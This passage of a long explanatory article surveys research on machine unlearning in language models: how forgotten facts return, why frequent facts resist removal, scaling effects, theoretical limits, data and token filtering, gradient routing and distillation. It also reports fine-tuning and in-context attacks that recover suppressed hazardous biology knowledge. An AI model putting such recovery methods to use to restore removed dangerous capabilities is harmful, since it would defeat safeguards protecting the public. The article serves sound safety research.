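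How well the model retained a fact depended on how later facts were taught. In a separate test, O'Neill and colleagues taught the model one fact and then ten others. The model answered 8% to 9% of questions about the first fact when the ten were taught as repeated statements, and 44% to 48% when they were taught as varied examples. How the first fact was taught had no clear effect. The amount of new knowledge was the same in both cases, so a lack of capacity can't explain the difference.

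Much of the lost knowledge also left a trace. O'Neill and colleagues tracked the probability the model gave to a plain statement of each fact. In the 54 cases from the runs with repeated statements where the model failed every question about a fact, a median of 69% of the original gain in log-probability remained. This is weaker evidence than a recovered answer, because a sentence can become more likely without the model being able to use the fact in it.

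In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on two groups of invented people, A and B, and then only on new people whose details overlapped with group B's. The model's recall of group A collapsed, but much of it returned as this training continued. Nobody from group A had appeared in the data again, so the facts must have been in the weights throughout. Recall later began a slow decline that did not reverse.

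To explain this, Palit and colleagues built a much simpler network in which each fact has a key, a list of numbers that stands for its subject:

kᵢ = √α · μ + √(1 − α) · eᵢ.

Here μ is a component that all the keys share, eᵢ is specific to fact i, and α sets how similar the keys are. When the new answers all come from one part of the vocabulary, learning them pushes the internal representation of every old fact in the same direction, at a speed proportional to α. Answers from that part of the vocabulary then outrank all others for every old fact. But because the representations move together, the differences between them survive. Even at the lowest point, the right answer for most facts in group A still ranked first among the answers from its own half of the vocabulary.

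Once the network has learned the new facts individually, the common shift becomes a hindrance, and training undoes it because of a step that keeps the representations at a constant length. Meanwhile, small changes specific to each fact build up and cause the permanent decline. In a pretrained language model, removing a single direction from each weight update also restored old facts. So forgetting can combine a large loss of access with a small loss of knowledge, and testing the model's answers measures only the total.

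### Facts that appear often are harder to unlearn

Capacity is a property of the whole network, so it can't explain why some of its facts are harder to unlearn than others. How often a fact appears in the training data can explain part of this. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) trained four GPT-2 models, with 20 million to 210 million parameters, on biographies of 10,000 invented people in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*. The biographies of about a sixth of the people appeared ten times as often as the others. The models also trained on questions and answers about half of the people, which taught them to answer questions about the other half.

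Krishnan and colleagues then made the models unlearn the answers to questions about one attribute, such as a person's employer. They tested the models by asking those questions and by giving them the beginning of a biography to complete. In the smallest model, scores on the questions fell below 20% for both frequent and rare people. But the model was still about 20 percentage points better at completing biographies of frequent people than of rare people, a difference that the questions alone would not have shown.

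The result depended on the method. When Krishnan and colleagues trained the models to reply "I don't know", the score for completing biographies never fell below 98% for either group. The models learned a new reply but kept almost all of the knowledge.

If each biography contained about as much information as Allen-Zhu and Li's, all 10,000 would total roughly half a million bits. That is just over 1% of the smallest model's capacity and about 0.1% of the largest's. All four models had plenty of room, so a lack of space doesn't explain why the frequent facts were harder to unlearn.

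The same pattern appeared in OLMo 7B, a model with public training data. Krishnan and colleagues tested national capitals, book authors and a mixture of facts from Wikipedia, and counted how often each subject appeared near its answer in the training text. The typical fact in the frequent group appeared at least 100 times as often as the typical fact in the rare group. For the same damage to the model's general performance, the frequent facts were harder to unlearn. Even when the model stopped answering questions about them correctly, it still scored at least 99% on a true-or-false version. Well-known capitals differ from obscure ones in more than frequency, but the experiment with invented people doesn't have this problem.

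This is compatible with the finding that models get popular facts wrong more easily after related updates, because the two studies measure different things. A popular fact has more related facts whose updates can disturb its answer, but the model has also had more chances to store it in ways that deliberate unlearning may not reach.

For hazardous knowledge, this suggests that textbook material will be the hardest to unlearn, though it is also the easiest to find elsewhere. A rare laboratory detail, if the model has stored it, may be easier to unlearn. But Krishnan and colleagues didn't retrain their models, so their results don't show whether the rare facts had been removed or would have come back.

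### Do larger models hold on to more?

In Krishnan and colleagues' experiment, the gap between the two tests widened as the models grew. Larger models were better at withholding answers to questions but could still complete the biographies. Krishnan and colleagues conclude that information becomes harder to erase completely as models grow, though their largest model had only 210 million parameters.

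Later results look different. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models of several sizes on TOFU's facts about fictitious authors, then made them unlearn a tenth of the material. Larger models memorized more during the initial training. The score for reproducing an answer's wording grew as model size to the power 0.269, so a model ten times larger would score about 1.9 times as high. The score on reworded questions grew more slowly, with an exponent of 0.111, so the same increase in size would raise it about 1.3 times.

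Di Gennaro and colleagues found that, after unlearning, both scores were similar across model sizes, while performance on material the models were meant to retain improved with size. This held for SimNPO, an existing simplified version of NPO, and for their own method, which makes each forgotten token less dominant over the most likely alternatives and stops once enough tokens pass a threshold. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) also reports better results for larger models on TOFU. Its overall score for SimNPO rose from 0.681 for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to 0.752 for an 8-billion-parameter one.

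These results conflict with Krishnan and colleagues' findings less than they appear to. The TOFU models learned the facts in fine-tuning, which was easier to undo than pretraining in earlier experiments. The scores also measure the models' output, and Krishnan and colleagues' larger models were also good at keeping forgotten material out of their output. Di Gennaro and colleagues prove that their stopping rule limits the chance that a model will reproduce a forgotten text. If at least 40 of the text's 50 tokens have a probability of one half or less, the chance of getting the whole text is at most 0.5⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. But a model can store a text that it is very unlikely to reproduce, so the limit doesn't show that the text is gone from the weights.

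Models that accept pictures as well as text give mixed results. *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember* (2026) found that the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA 1.5 kept more of its other knowledge than the 7-billion version, but was harder to make forget. *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026) found no consistent benefit from size. In one comparison of the same two models, the main measure of remaining knowledge was 42.38% for both, but two other measures of leaked information rose from 12% to 22% and from 13% to 31% in the larger model. In the Qwen3-VL family, the 8-billion-parameter version forgot the most, but its accuracy on the people it was supposed to remember dropped to 64%. The 4-billion version forgot less and kept that accuracy at 94%.

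Little evidence comes from large models. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that most experiments use models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. One exception is *Forget What Comes Next* (2026), which lowered Llama 3 70B's accuracy on WMDP's cyber security questions from 53.0% to 27.6%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while accuracy on MMLU fell by only 0.2 points. So suppression can be precise in a large model, but a low score alone doesn't show how much of the knowledge retraining would bring back.

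### Why extra parameters can help and hurt

Work on image classifiers suggests a reason for these mixed results. In *How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?*, Alon and Dar (2025) varied the width of three network designs and tested five unlearning methods, tuning each method for each width. They called a network overparameterized if it misclassified fewer than 0.1% of its training images, and underparameterized if it misclassified more than 10%.

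The study tested unlearning for two goals, privacy and bias removal. For privacy, an outsider should be unable to tell a forgotten picture from one the network was never trained on. For bias removal, the network should stop giving the forgotten pictures their old labels. Overparameterized networks usually did best on both, with a reasonable loss of accuracy on new pictures. However, one method that didn't use the forgotten pictures failed to remove bias in wide networks, which had memorized those pictures. Some narrow networks also did well on privacy, but mainly because they had memorized little to begin with.

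Alon and Dar then mapped how the networks' decisions had changed, and found that wide networks could change their answers close to the forgotten pictures and keep them the same elsewhere, while changes in narrow networks spread further. This local control helps a developer who wants to correct a few labels without damaging the rest. It may also explain why Krishnan and colleagues' larger models could stop answering questions about a person while still completing that person's biography. If the training only penalises answers to questions, a larger network may be able to change little beyond those answers, which can leave the stored fact intact.

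*Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* (Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai, 2025) describes a more basic problem. A network that fits all its training data perfectly has the lowest possible error on the retain set before any unlearning, while it still has everything it learned from the forget set. Low error on the retain set therefore can't show that the network has forgotten anything.

They also prove that methods based on the gradient of the error can fail completely in this case. The gradient tells training which way to move the weights, and at a perfect fit it is zero for both the forget set and the retain set. An update calculated there leaves the weights θ* where they were, apart from any random noise ξ that the method adds:

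θ(after unlearning) = θ* + ξ.

This doesn't contradict Alon and Dar's results. Their classifiers labelled nearly every training picture correctly, but the usual error measure keeps falling as a classifier becomes more confident and never reaches zero, so there was still a gradient to follow. Language models are even further from a perfect fit, because they can't store most of their training text. Block and colleagues' remedy is to look for the simplest network that still fits the retained data, which favours discarding whatever the network needed only to fit the forget set.

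### Some kinds of deletion need more memory

*Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) proves that, for one kind of deletion, unlearning is harder when the model has stored less about its data. In this setting, called forget-only unlearning, the procedure receives the trained model and the examples to delete, but none of the remaining data. Its output must be close to what retraining without those examples would have produced.

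A very simple learner takes numbers labelled yes or no and stores only the smallest yes. If one dataset has a yes at 5, 6 and 40, and another has a yes at 5, 30 and 40, the learner stores 5 in both cases. Retraining without the 5 would give 6 for the first dataset and 30 for the second. An unlearning procedure asked to delete the 5 receives the same model and the same request in both cases, so it can't determine which answer is right. It could match retraining in both cases only if the model had also stored the next smallest yes, which isn't needed for prediction.

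Radić and colleagues turn this into a lower limit on memory. Let M be the trained model, S its training data, U₁ to U_K a series of possible deletion requests, and Wᵢ the model that retraining would give after request Uᵢ. Then

I(M; S) ≥ Σ H(Wᵢ | W₁, …, Wᵢ₋₁, U₁, …, Uᵢ) − an allowance for error.

The left side is the number of bits the model holds about its data. Each term on the right is the uncertainty about one retrained model for someone who already knows the earlier ones and the requests, so the sum counts only new information. The allowance grows as the required match with retraining gets looser.

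Suppose the learner with the smallest yes has 1,000 examples and 1,024,000 possible positions. In the case that Radić and colleagues construct, the ordinary learner holds log₂(1,024,000 / 1,000) = 10 bits about its data. To support deleting up to 100 examples, it would have to hold about 1,000 bits, less the allowance. The gap can be even wider. In their example of ridge regression, a standard method for fitting a line or plane to data, the fitted model is always zero and holds no information about its data, but supporting deletions would still take memory that grows in proportion to the number of examples.

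If a model lacks the capacity to hold the information that future deletions would need, no forget-only procedure can carry them all out. Radić and colleagues point out that a learner that outputs a single number can't store this extra information, so it would need a different kind of output. They haven't worked out the limit for language models, and it doesn't apply to the many unlearning methods that use a retain set. Plain gradient ascent is closer to the forget-only case.

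Even for gradient ascent, the theorem doesn't imply that hazardous knowledge can't be removed. The extra memory is needed to work out what the retrained model would have been for every possible dataset and allowed request. A developer who wants to remove a dangerous skill has one model and one subject, and would accept any model that lacks the skill and still works well. Setting every weight to zero removes all hazardous knowledge without any information about the remaining data, but it fails Radić and colleagues' test because the result is nothing like a retrained model. A model can also pass the test and still have the hazardous knowledge, as the earlier example of the deleted web page showed.

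## What if the knowledge is never stored, or the weights are rebuilt?

Unlearning methods try to remove knowledge that is already stored somewhere in a network's weights. Developers can avoid this problem by keeping the knowledge out of the training data, by making the network store it in a place they can delete, or by training against it throughout pretraining. If the model is already trained, they can apply unlearning and then train a new network to copy its outputs. All of these approaches take more planning or computing power than ordinary unlearning, but in most tests they make the knowledge harder to recover.

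### Leaving documents out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text on the hazardous biology that WMDP tests. Their filter has two stages. The first searches each document for 6,178 technical terms that a language model had picked out of papers on hazardous biology. About 92% of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and are kept without further checks. In the second stage, a small classifier determines which of the remaining documents to discard. Filtering all the training data this way takes less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

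The "strong" filter skips the classifier and discards every document with two or more of the terms. It removed 8.4% of documents from the main phase of pretraining and 9.4% from a shorter final phase with more science and question answering. The "weak" filter uses the classifier in the final phase only, where it removed 5.0%. All the models trained on the same number of tokens.

Many WMDP questions are easy to guess. Three language models that saw only the four options, without the question, picked the right one 50% to 55% of the time, when chance is 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the 405 questions that all three guessed correctly, which left 868. They also ran a version that hides the options and checks which of the four answers the model assigns the highest probability, where chance is also 25%.

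| Model | Harder multiple-choice questions | Options hidden | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the options were hidden, but still scored about ten points above chance when they were visible, probably because general biology knowledge and test-taking skill help to rule out wrong answers. Further training on other multiple-choice questions raised the scores of the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one by about two points each, so it didn't close the gap between them.

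These scores also show roughly how a model does on WMDP if it never learned the material. The filtered models scored about 40% on the full set of biology questions. In an experiment described earlier, RMU lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score to about 27% on a selection of these questions. That is probably lower than a model without the knowledge would score, so it is not necessarily a better result.

### How well the filter holds

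O'Brien and colleagues tested how quickly the filtered models could learn what they had missed by fine-tuning them on papers about hazardous biology for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best existing safeguards. Those safeguards were versions of circuit breaking, which trains small adapters so that the model's activations on hazardous text are at right angles to the original ones. The researchers had applied them to the unfiltered model, which still had the knowledge, so fine-tuning could uncover it.

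Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text gives better evidence of whether a model stores hazardous knowledge, because the text doesn't teach that knowledge. It quickly undid circuit breaking but didn't improve the filtered models' scores. The circuit-broken model must have kept the knowledge despite its safeguard, while the filtered models seem to have had little to recover.

Ten thousand steps is still a modest amount of training. Each attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good data to be harder to get than compute, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. The resistance isn't permanent either, since the filtered model in Rosati and colleagues' experiments eventually lost it.

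Filtering the training data also can't stop a model from using text in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and put the relevant abstract before each question. The filtered models answered well. Models with circuit breaking often failed even though the abstract contained the answer, so the two defences complement each other, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with an abstract in the prompt. This weakness matters less if the user had to find the abstract first, because they could also read it. If a company offers the model only through an interface, the model's ability to use supplied text may even be useful, because the company could give trusted users access to a database of sensitive papers and keep it from everyone else.

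Filtering seems to work for facts but not for attitudes. O'Brien and colleagues tested two 1.7-billion-parameter models from another group, one of them trained on data without toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly harder to fine-tune into complying with harmful requests, and it was easier to push into bad behavior with examples in the prompt. The researchers suggest that a model can learn rudeness or willingness to help with a crime from almost any text because neither requires precise knowledge, whereas a fact about a virus comes from a small set of documents.

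The filter doesn't have to catch all of those documents, because a model may learn nothing about a fact that appears too rarely, as Gu and colleagues found. In a test on labelled papers, the list of terms caught 98% of the hazardous ones. If it does as well on a fact that appears in 500 documents, only ten of them will remain in the training data. But at the rate Gu and colleagues measured, a model about 30 times larger could learn a fact that is 50 times rarer, which would cancel the filter's effect. The misses are also unlikely to be random. If a fact usually appears in wording that the list doesn't cover, most of its mentions will get through.

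### Filtering single tokens

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole page, even if only two sentences on it are a problem. A model can learn from passages that short, as GPT-2 did when it picked up some basic French from phrases in English pages. Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore filtered individual tokens in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to remove it while preserving biology, the most closely related subject.

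The researchers trained a classifier to mark medical tokens, then tried two ways of handling them. In the first, called loss masking, the model reads the marked tokens but isn't trained to predict them. The second replaces them with a placeholder, so the model never reads them. The models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters.

Rathi and Radford measured the effect by asking how little training an unfiltered model would need to be equally bad at medicine:

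slowdown = computation used for the filtered model / computation an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well.

At the largest model size, replacing tokens gave a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold, compared with about 30-fold for document filtering. The model trained with tokens replaced therefore predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered one given one seven-thousandth of the training. It scored close to chance on two medical exams. It knew slightly less biology, and its performance on other subjects didn't noticeably change. When asked common health questions, it still used medical words but almost never correctly, and one answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

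The slowdown grew with model size, but it is measured relative to unfiltered models. Larger filtered models still got better at predicting medical text, only more slowly. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through the filter, and their largest model was too small to test this.

The method also depends on accurate labels. When the researchers flipped some labels at random, even small increases in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by discarding more text, but the model then learns somewhat less of everything else.

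A model can still learn to refuse questions about a subject that was filtered out of its training data. After the same refusal training, the token-filtered model trained with placeholders refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and rarely refused anything else. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think refusal is easy to teach after token filtering because the model only has to distinguish familiar from unfamiliar text. Distinguishing two unfamiliar fields is harder, and the filtered models were worse than the unfiltered one at telling neurology from infectious disease.

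### Giving the knowledge a place of its own

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, let the model learn from unwanted text but control which weights that text can change. They reserve a small part of every layer and train in three ways, depending on the label:

- Text labelled as unwanted changes only the reserved weights.
- For some of the text labelled as harmless, they switch the reserved weights off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
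- All other text trains the whole network as usual.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. The unwanted knowledge may be spread across every layer, but the developer chose in advance which weights to delete.

Shilov and colleagues tested the method on a model with 254 million parameters, trained on English Wikipedia. The unwanted subject was biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. They compared this model with two others trained on filtered text. The weak filter removed the biology articles, and the strict one also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. At any given level of performance on other subjects, their model was worse at biology than either filtered model. It needed 5% or 6% more computation than ordinary training to reach the same general performance (the paper gives both figures).

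The reserved part was only one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward units in each layer. That is at most 8 million parameters, which could store about 16 million bits at 2 bits each. At the earlier rate of 0.68 bits per word, the biology articles would contain up to 70 million bits, so the reserved weights probably couldn't have held all of that information. This doesn't interfere with removal, because labelled articles can't change any other weights, so whatever doesn't fit is not learned. The shortfall would matter to a developer who wants to keep a second copy of the model, with the reserved weights intact, for trusted biologists.

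The main advantage over filtering is that the method can tolerate missed labels. In a smaller experiment, researchers trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with the aim of removing the Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. Once the reserved weights had begun to specialise in Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text also mostly changed those weights. Less leaked into the rest of the network as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. But Spanish is easy to tell apart from English, and hazardous virology may be harder to separate from ordinary virology.

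How quickly a model relearns a subject gives some idea of how much the deletion left behind. Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned each Wikipedia model until it predicted biology articles as well as a model trained on everything. Their own model and the strictly filtered one each needed 92 million tokens of biology, the weakly filtered one needed 85 million, and a model unlearned with RMU needed 13 million. Their model seems to have needed more than the weakly filtered one partly because its general performance was weaker. When they compared it with a less trained version of the weakly filtered model, the two relearning curves met in the later stages. Although their model had trained on biology, it relearned the subject about as slowly as models that had never seen the biology articles, which suggests that most of what it had stored about biology was in the deleted weights.

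### Training against the subject from the start

Filtering discards text that a developer could use as negative examples. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used it that way. They removed the most medical documents from the training data, up to 20% of the tokens. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they ran one step of gradient ascent on the most medical quarter of the removed text. This added about 2% to the computation. Medicine was again a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

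They fine-tuned each model on medical research papers and counted the tokens it needed to match an unfiltered model of the same size at predicting other papers. The table gives the results for the smallest and largest models.

| Training | Tokens needed, 113 million parameters | Tokens needed, 1.03 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Document filter | 0.13 million | 0.10 million |
| Token filter | 0.16 million | 0.23 million |
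| Document filter, then RMU | 0.17 million | 0.15 million |
| Document filter with suppression during pretraining | 0.39 million | 2.09 million |

At the largest model size, suppression during pretraining raised the amount of fine-tuning needed from 0.10 million to 2.09 million tokens, a more than 20-fold increase. Even the larger amount is only 0.01% of the tokens used in pretraining. The exact ratio is uncertain because Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model only once and used slightly different settings at the largest size.

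The measure is prediction error on medical papers, which depends on their style and vocabulary as well as their facts, so it doesn't show whether a model can recall a particular treatment or dose. Glarou and Jaggi also measured the probability the models assigned to the correct answers to medical questions. By this test, the suppressed models did worse than those with only a document filter throughout a much longer attack, but by the end they were no worse than those with a token filter.

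One of their smaller experiments shows why performance before fine-tuning is a poor guide to resistance. Training algorithms track running averages of past adjustments, and the researchers normally kept separate averages for ordinary training and suppression. When they used the same averages for both in a 113-million-parameter model, its error on medical papers was 10.99 above the unfiltered model's, instead of 0.47 above. But both versions needed only about 1.6 times as much fine-tuning as a filtered model, and nearly all of the extra error disappeared within the first few steps.

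The slower relearning may not mean that the suppressed model stores less medical knowledge. Some medical text gets past a document filter, and suppression may have removed what the model learned from it. But the suppressed model needed nine times as many tokens to relearn medicine as the model trained with a token filter, even though that model had trained on much less medical text than a document filter lets through, so missing knowledge may not explain all of the slowdown. Gradient ascent could have left the weights in a state from which medicine is unusually hard to learn, as seems to have happened with the forgotten digit in the image generators described earlier. Glarou and Jaggi leave open whether their models hold less medical knowledge or organise it differently.

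### Copying an unlearned model into new weights

Changes to pretraining don't help a developer who already has a finished model. Lee and colleagues drew a remedy from their experiment with the bilingual model, in which only the fresh copy relearned Korean slowly. They first used an ordinary method to unlearn the unwanted ability, then used distillation to train a randomly initialized network on the unlearned model's predictions.

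This leaves hidden knowledge behind because the new network never has access to the old weights. If Y is the fact to remove, X the text used for copying and O the old model's predictions on that text, then the new weights θ′ satisfy

I(θ′, Y) ≤ I((X, O), Y).

This follows from a general rule of information theory, that processing data can't add information to it. The new network can hold no more bits about the fact than the text and the old model's predictions contain. If the old model stores the year in its weights but its predictions give no hint of it, the new network can't learn the year from them. But if the old model gives a telltale wrong answer every time, the new network can learn to give it too.

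The bound also implies that the copy is only as good as the unlearning before it, and the results fit this. On arithmetic, one method trained the model to spread its predictions evenly over all tokens whenever it saw multiplication or division. This cut accuracy on those problems to 1.3% and kept it at 80% on addition and subtraction. RMU left accuracy at 6.8% on multiplication and division and 62% on addition and subtraction, and the copy of the RMU model relearned the removed skills faster than the copy of the other model. When the unlearning was better, some copies relearned almost as slowly as a model that had never been exposed to the removed material.

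Training a whole network from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it. Their method, UNDO, starts the copy from

θ(start) = (1 − α) · θ(unlearned) + α · β · N,

where N is random noise, β sets its size and α sets how much of the old network to give up. The damaged network then learns to copy the undamaged one. As α rose, the result became more resistant and the repair took longer. On the language and arithmetic tasks, the strongest settings matched a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the computation. This comes on top of the original pretraining, which the developer has already paid for. The researchers had to label only about 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas a filter has to judge all of it.

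The information bound no longer applies to UNDO, because part of the old network survives in the starting weights. In the extreme case where β is zero, the first step only shrinks every weight by the same factor. Anyone who knew the factor could reverse the shrinking (apart from rounding), so this step removes nothing. Any removal has to happen during the repair, as the weights move away from where they started.

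Lee and colleagues tested this version on WMDP, using Google's published model Gemma 2 2B with α set to 0.25. The resulting model relearned hazardous biology and cyber security more slowly than the same model after unlearning alone, but its MMLU score was 4.88% lower on average. Other methods achieved a similar balance between resistance and general ability, so this one no longer had the clear lead it had on the artificial tasks. The researchers attribute the weaker result to a short repair, which used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining. That is plausible, but nobody has shown that a full repair would do better on a model of this kind.

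The method may be cheapest for developers who already distil large models into smaller ones to save running costs, because they would only have to add the unlearning step before distilling.

### Why the advantage of filtering varies so much

Four of these studies compare document filtering with changes to a finished model, and they disagree about how much better filtering is. The last column shows how much retraining the filtered model withstood, as a multiple of what the changed model withstood.

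| Study | Parameters | Unwanted subject | Comparison method | Advantage of document filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Hazardous biology | Circuit breaking | more than 10 times |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology | RMU | 6.5 times (weak filter) |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Medicine | RMU | 1.5 times |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | Medicine | RMU after filtering | 0.7 times |

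Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to a model that they had already filtered, so the last figure doesn't show that RMU beats filtering. RMU added about half as much resistance as filtering had provided, but this result can't show how well RMU would work on a model that had learned medicine in full. The other studies used unlearning or circuit breaking as an alternative to filtering.

Rathi and Radford's small advantage has a different explanation. Their document filter left a good deal of medical content in the data, as its 30-fold slowdown shows, so the filtered model had less to relearn. When they replaced medical tokens, the model withstood 13 times as much retraining as the one unlearned with RMU. The RMU model had started with a much higher error on medical text than any of the filtered models, but its error dropped almost as soon as fine-tuning began.

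The choice of target probably matters too. Shilov and colleagues measured how much training their models needed to match one that had read about 137 million tokens of Wikipedia's biology articles, and they tested on more articles of the same kind. The weakly filtered model needed 85 million tokens, well over half of what it had missed. In the two medical studies, the unfiltered models had learned mostly from educational web pages but were tested on research papers. A filtered model fine-tuned on papers soon learns how papers are written, which the unfiltered model had less chance to do. The filtered model can therefore reach the same average error while still knowing less medicine, which may be why Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model caught up after reading less than one book. Learning how papers are written helps much less with O'Brien and colleagues' questions, which test particular facts,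 and their filtered models resisted relearning for far longer.

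## Can a model work out again what was removed?

A model may be able to work out some of the knowledge that filtering or unlearning removed. Arithmetic is the simplest example. There are 810,000 ways to multiply one three-digit number by another, and storing the answers as unrelated facts would take about 16 million bits, at 20 bits each. A short program for long multiplication gives the same answers in a few thousand bits. If a model can multiply, removing the fact that 347 × 682 = 236,654 achieves nothing, because the model can calculate the answer again. Counting stored facts can therefore badly underestimate what a model can do, as with Song and Ye's networks, which learned the rule behind an arithmetic table without memorizing the table.

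### Arbitrary details and derivable principles

Suppose Y is the answer to a question and G is the general knowledge that a developer wants to keep. H(Y | G) is the uncertainty about Y, in bits, that remains once G is known. An unlearning method that leaves G intact can remove at most this many bits about Y. For the birth date of one of Allen-Zhu and Li's invented people, H(Y | G) is the full 16 bits, because general knowledge doesn't help to predict the date. For the product of two numbers, it is zero, because the answer can be worked out from the rules of arithmetic.

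Deeb and Roger limit their definition of removal to facts that are practically impossible to guess. The definition would not work for arithmetic, because it assumes the answer could have been different, and 347 × 682 has only one possible answer. The mutual information between the weights and that answer is therefore zero for every model, including one that multiplies perfectly.

Entropy also doesn't measure how hard something is to work out. The product of two large prime numbers determines both of them, so H(Y | G) is zero for anyone who knows the product, but finding the primes can take longer than anyone can wait. A principle may take up very few bits and still be extremely hard to discover.

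Language models appear to do simple mathematics by applying procedures. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes et al., 2024) estimated how much each of 5 million pretraining documents had influenced the answers of two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 mathematical ones, such as (7 − 4) × 7. The answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions in the smaller model and 30% in the larger one. For the mathematical questions it almost never did, even when it was somewhere in the 5 million. Documents that influenced the answer to one mathematical question also tended to influence answers to others of the same type with different numbers, and many of these documents demonstrated a method. The 5 million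 documents were only a sample of the pretraining data, but this limitation applies to both kinds of question.

### Facts that follow from other facts

Many facts fall between a random birthday, which can't be deduced, and the product of two numbers, which can be calculated. A model that forgets that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings can work it out if it still knows that they have the same parents. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced the term "deep unlearning" for the stricter goal of making the forgotten fact impossible to deduce from those that remain.

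In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) measured how much difference this makes. They unlearned 200 facts in each of two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, then collected related facts that remained in the models. Another model judged how confidently someone could infer the missing fact from the related ones alone. By this measure, unlearning was in most cases at least 20% less effective than when the researchers checked only the fact itself. Some of the inferences were closer to good guesses than to deductions, though. In one case, the judge inferred that B+H Architects had created Brookfield Place in Toronto because the firm was known for Brookfield Office Properties, which owns the building.

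The obvious remedy is to unlearn the supporting facts too, but this can do a lot of damage. In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) chose 100 facts about the Harry Potter books for each of two larger models and searched for chains of other facts that imply them. A chain fails if any fact in it is missing, so unlearning one fact in each chain should be enough. They looked for the set of facts whose removal would break every chain they had found with the least damage, treating a fact as a greater loss if the model was more confident about it.

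The table shows their results with NPO and a retain set. The chain score is 0 if unlearning didn't weaken the chains and 1 if it broke them all. The other columns show the share of nearby, unrelated facts on which the model's answer stayed the same.

| What they unlearned | Chain score, Qwen3.5 27B | Nearby answers unchanged | Chain score, Gemma 4 31B | Nearby answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
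| Only the chosen facts | 0.56 | 95% | 0.39 | 93% |
| Chosen facts and all supporting facts | 0.95 | 61% | 1.00 | 20% |
| Chosen facts and one or more links in each chain | 0.88 | 89% | 0.58 | 84% |

The score measures the models' confidence in the supporting facts, so it doesn't show whether they would draw the conclusion. The selective method also became less effective as the list of facts grew. On Qwen, its average score across five unlearning methods was 0.99 for 50 facts and 0.73 for 200. A hazardous subject may involve far more facts, and much of the supporting knowledge is ordinary biology and chemistry, which developers want to keep.

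### Reinventing algorithms

Inventing an algorithm takes much more reasoning than noticing that two people have the same parents. *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (Zhao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could reinvent 20 foundational algorithms in computer science, such as Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The models were Gemma 4 12B and two versions of Qwen3 4B, one of which reasons at length before answering.

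The researchers made each model forget one algorithm at a time. They first trained the model to say "I don't know", then used reinforcement learning to reward readable answers that revealed nothing about the algorithm. The training used questions about concepts and none of the programming problems the model was given later. In a separate test, an average of 90% to 96% of the models' answers showed no knowledge of the algorithm.

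The models then had to solve programming problems with time limits strict enough to rule out the usual alternatives. They could run code, and after a failed submission they reviewed their work and tried again. Each model made 128 attempts per algorithm with no hint, 128 with a general hint and 128 with a step-by-step explanation. The researchers checked accepted solutions by hand. The table shows the average percentage of successful attempts before and after unlearning.

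| Model | No hint | General hint | Step-by-step explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B Thinking | 80.7 → 30.1 | 77.8 → 38.8 | 79.3 → 72.5 |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 38.0 → 6.6 | 39.6 → 13.3 | 44.8 → 46.6 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 80.3 → 35.2 | 83.3 → 40.5 | 84.3 → 73.2 |

Without hints, no model recovered 9 of the 20 algorithms. Difficulty explains much of the pattern. Zhao and colleagues used ratings from Luogu, a competitive programming site, for problems that call for each algorithm. At least one model recovered 11 of the 12 algorithms at levels 2 and 3, but none recovered any of the 6 at levels 4 to 7. (The other two had no rating, and no model recovered them either.)

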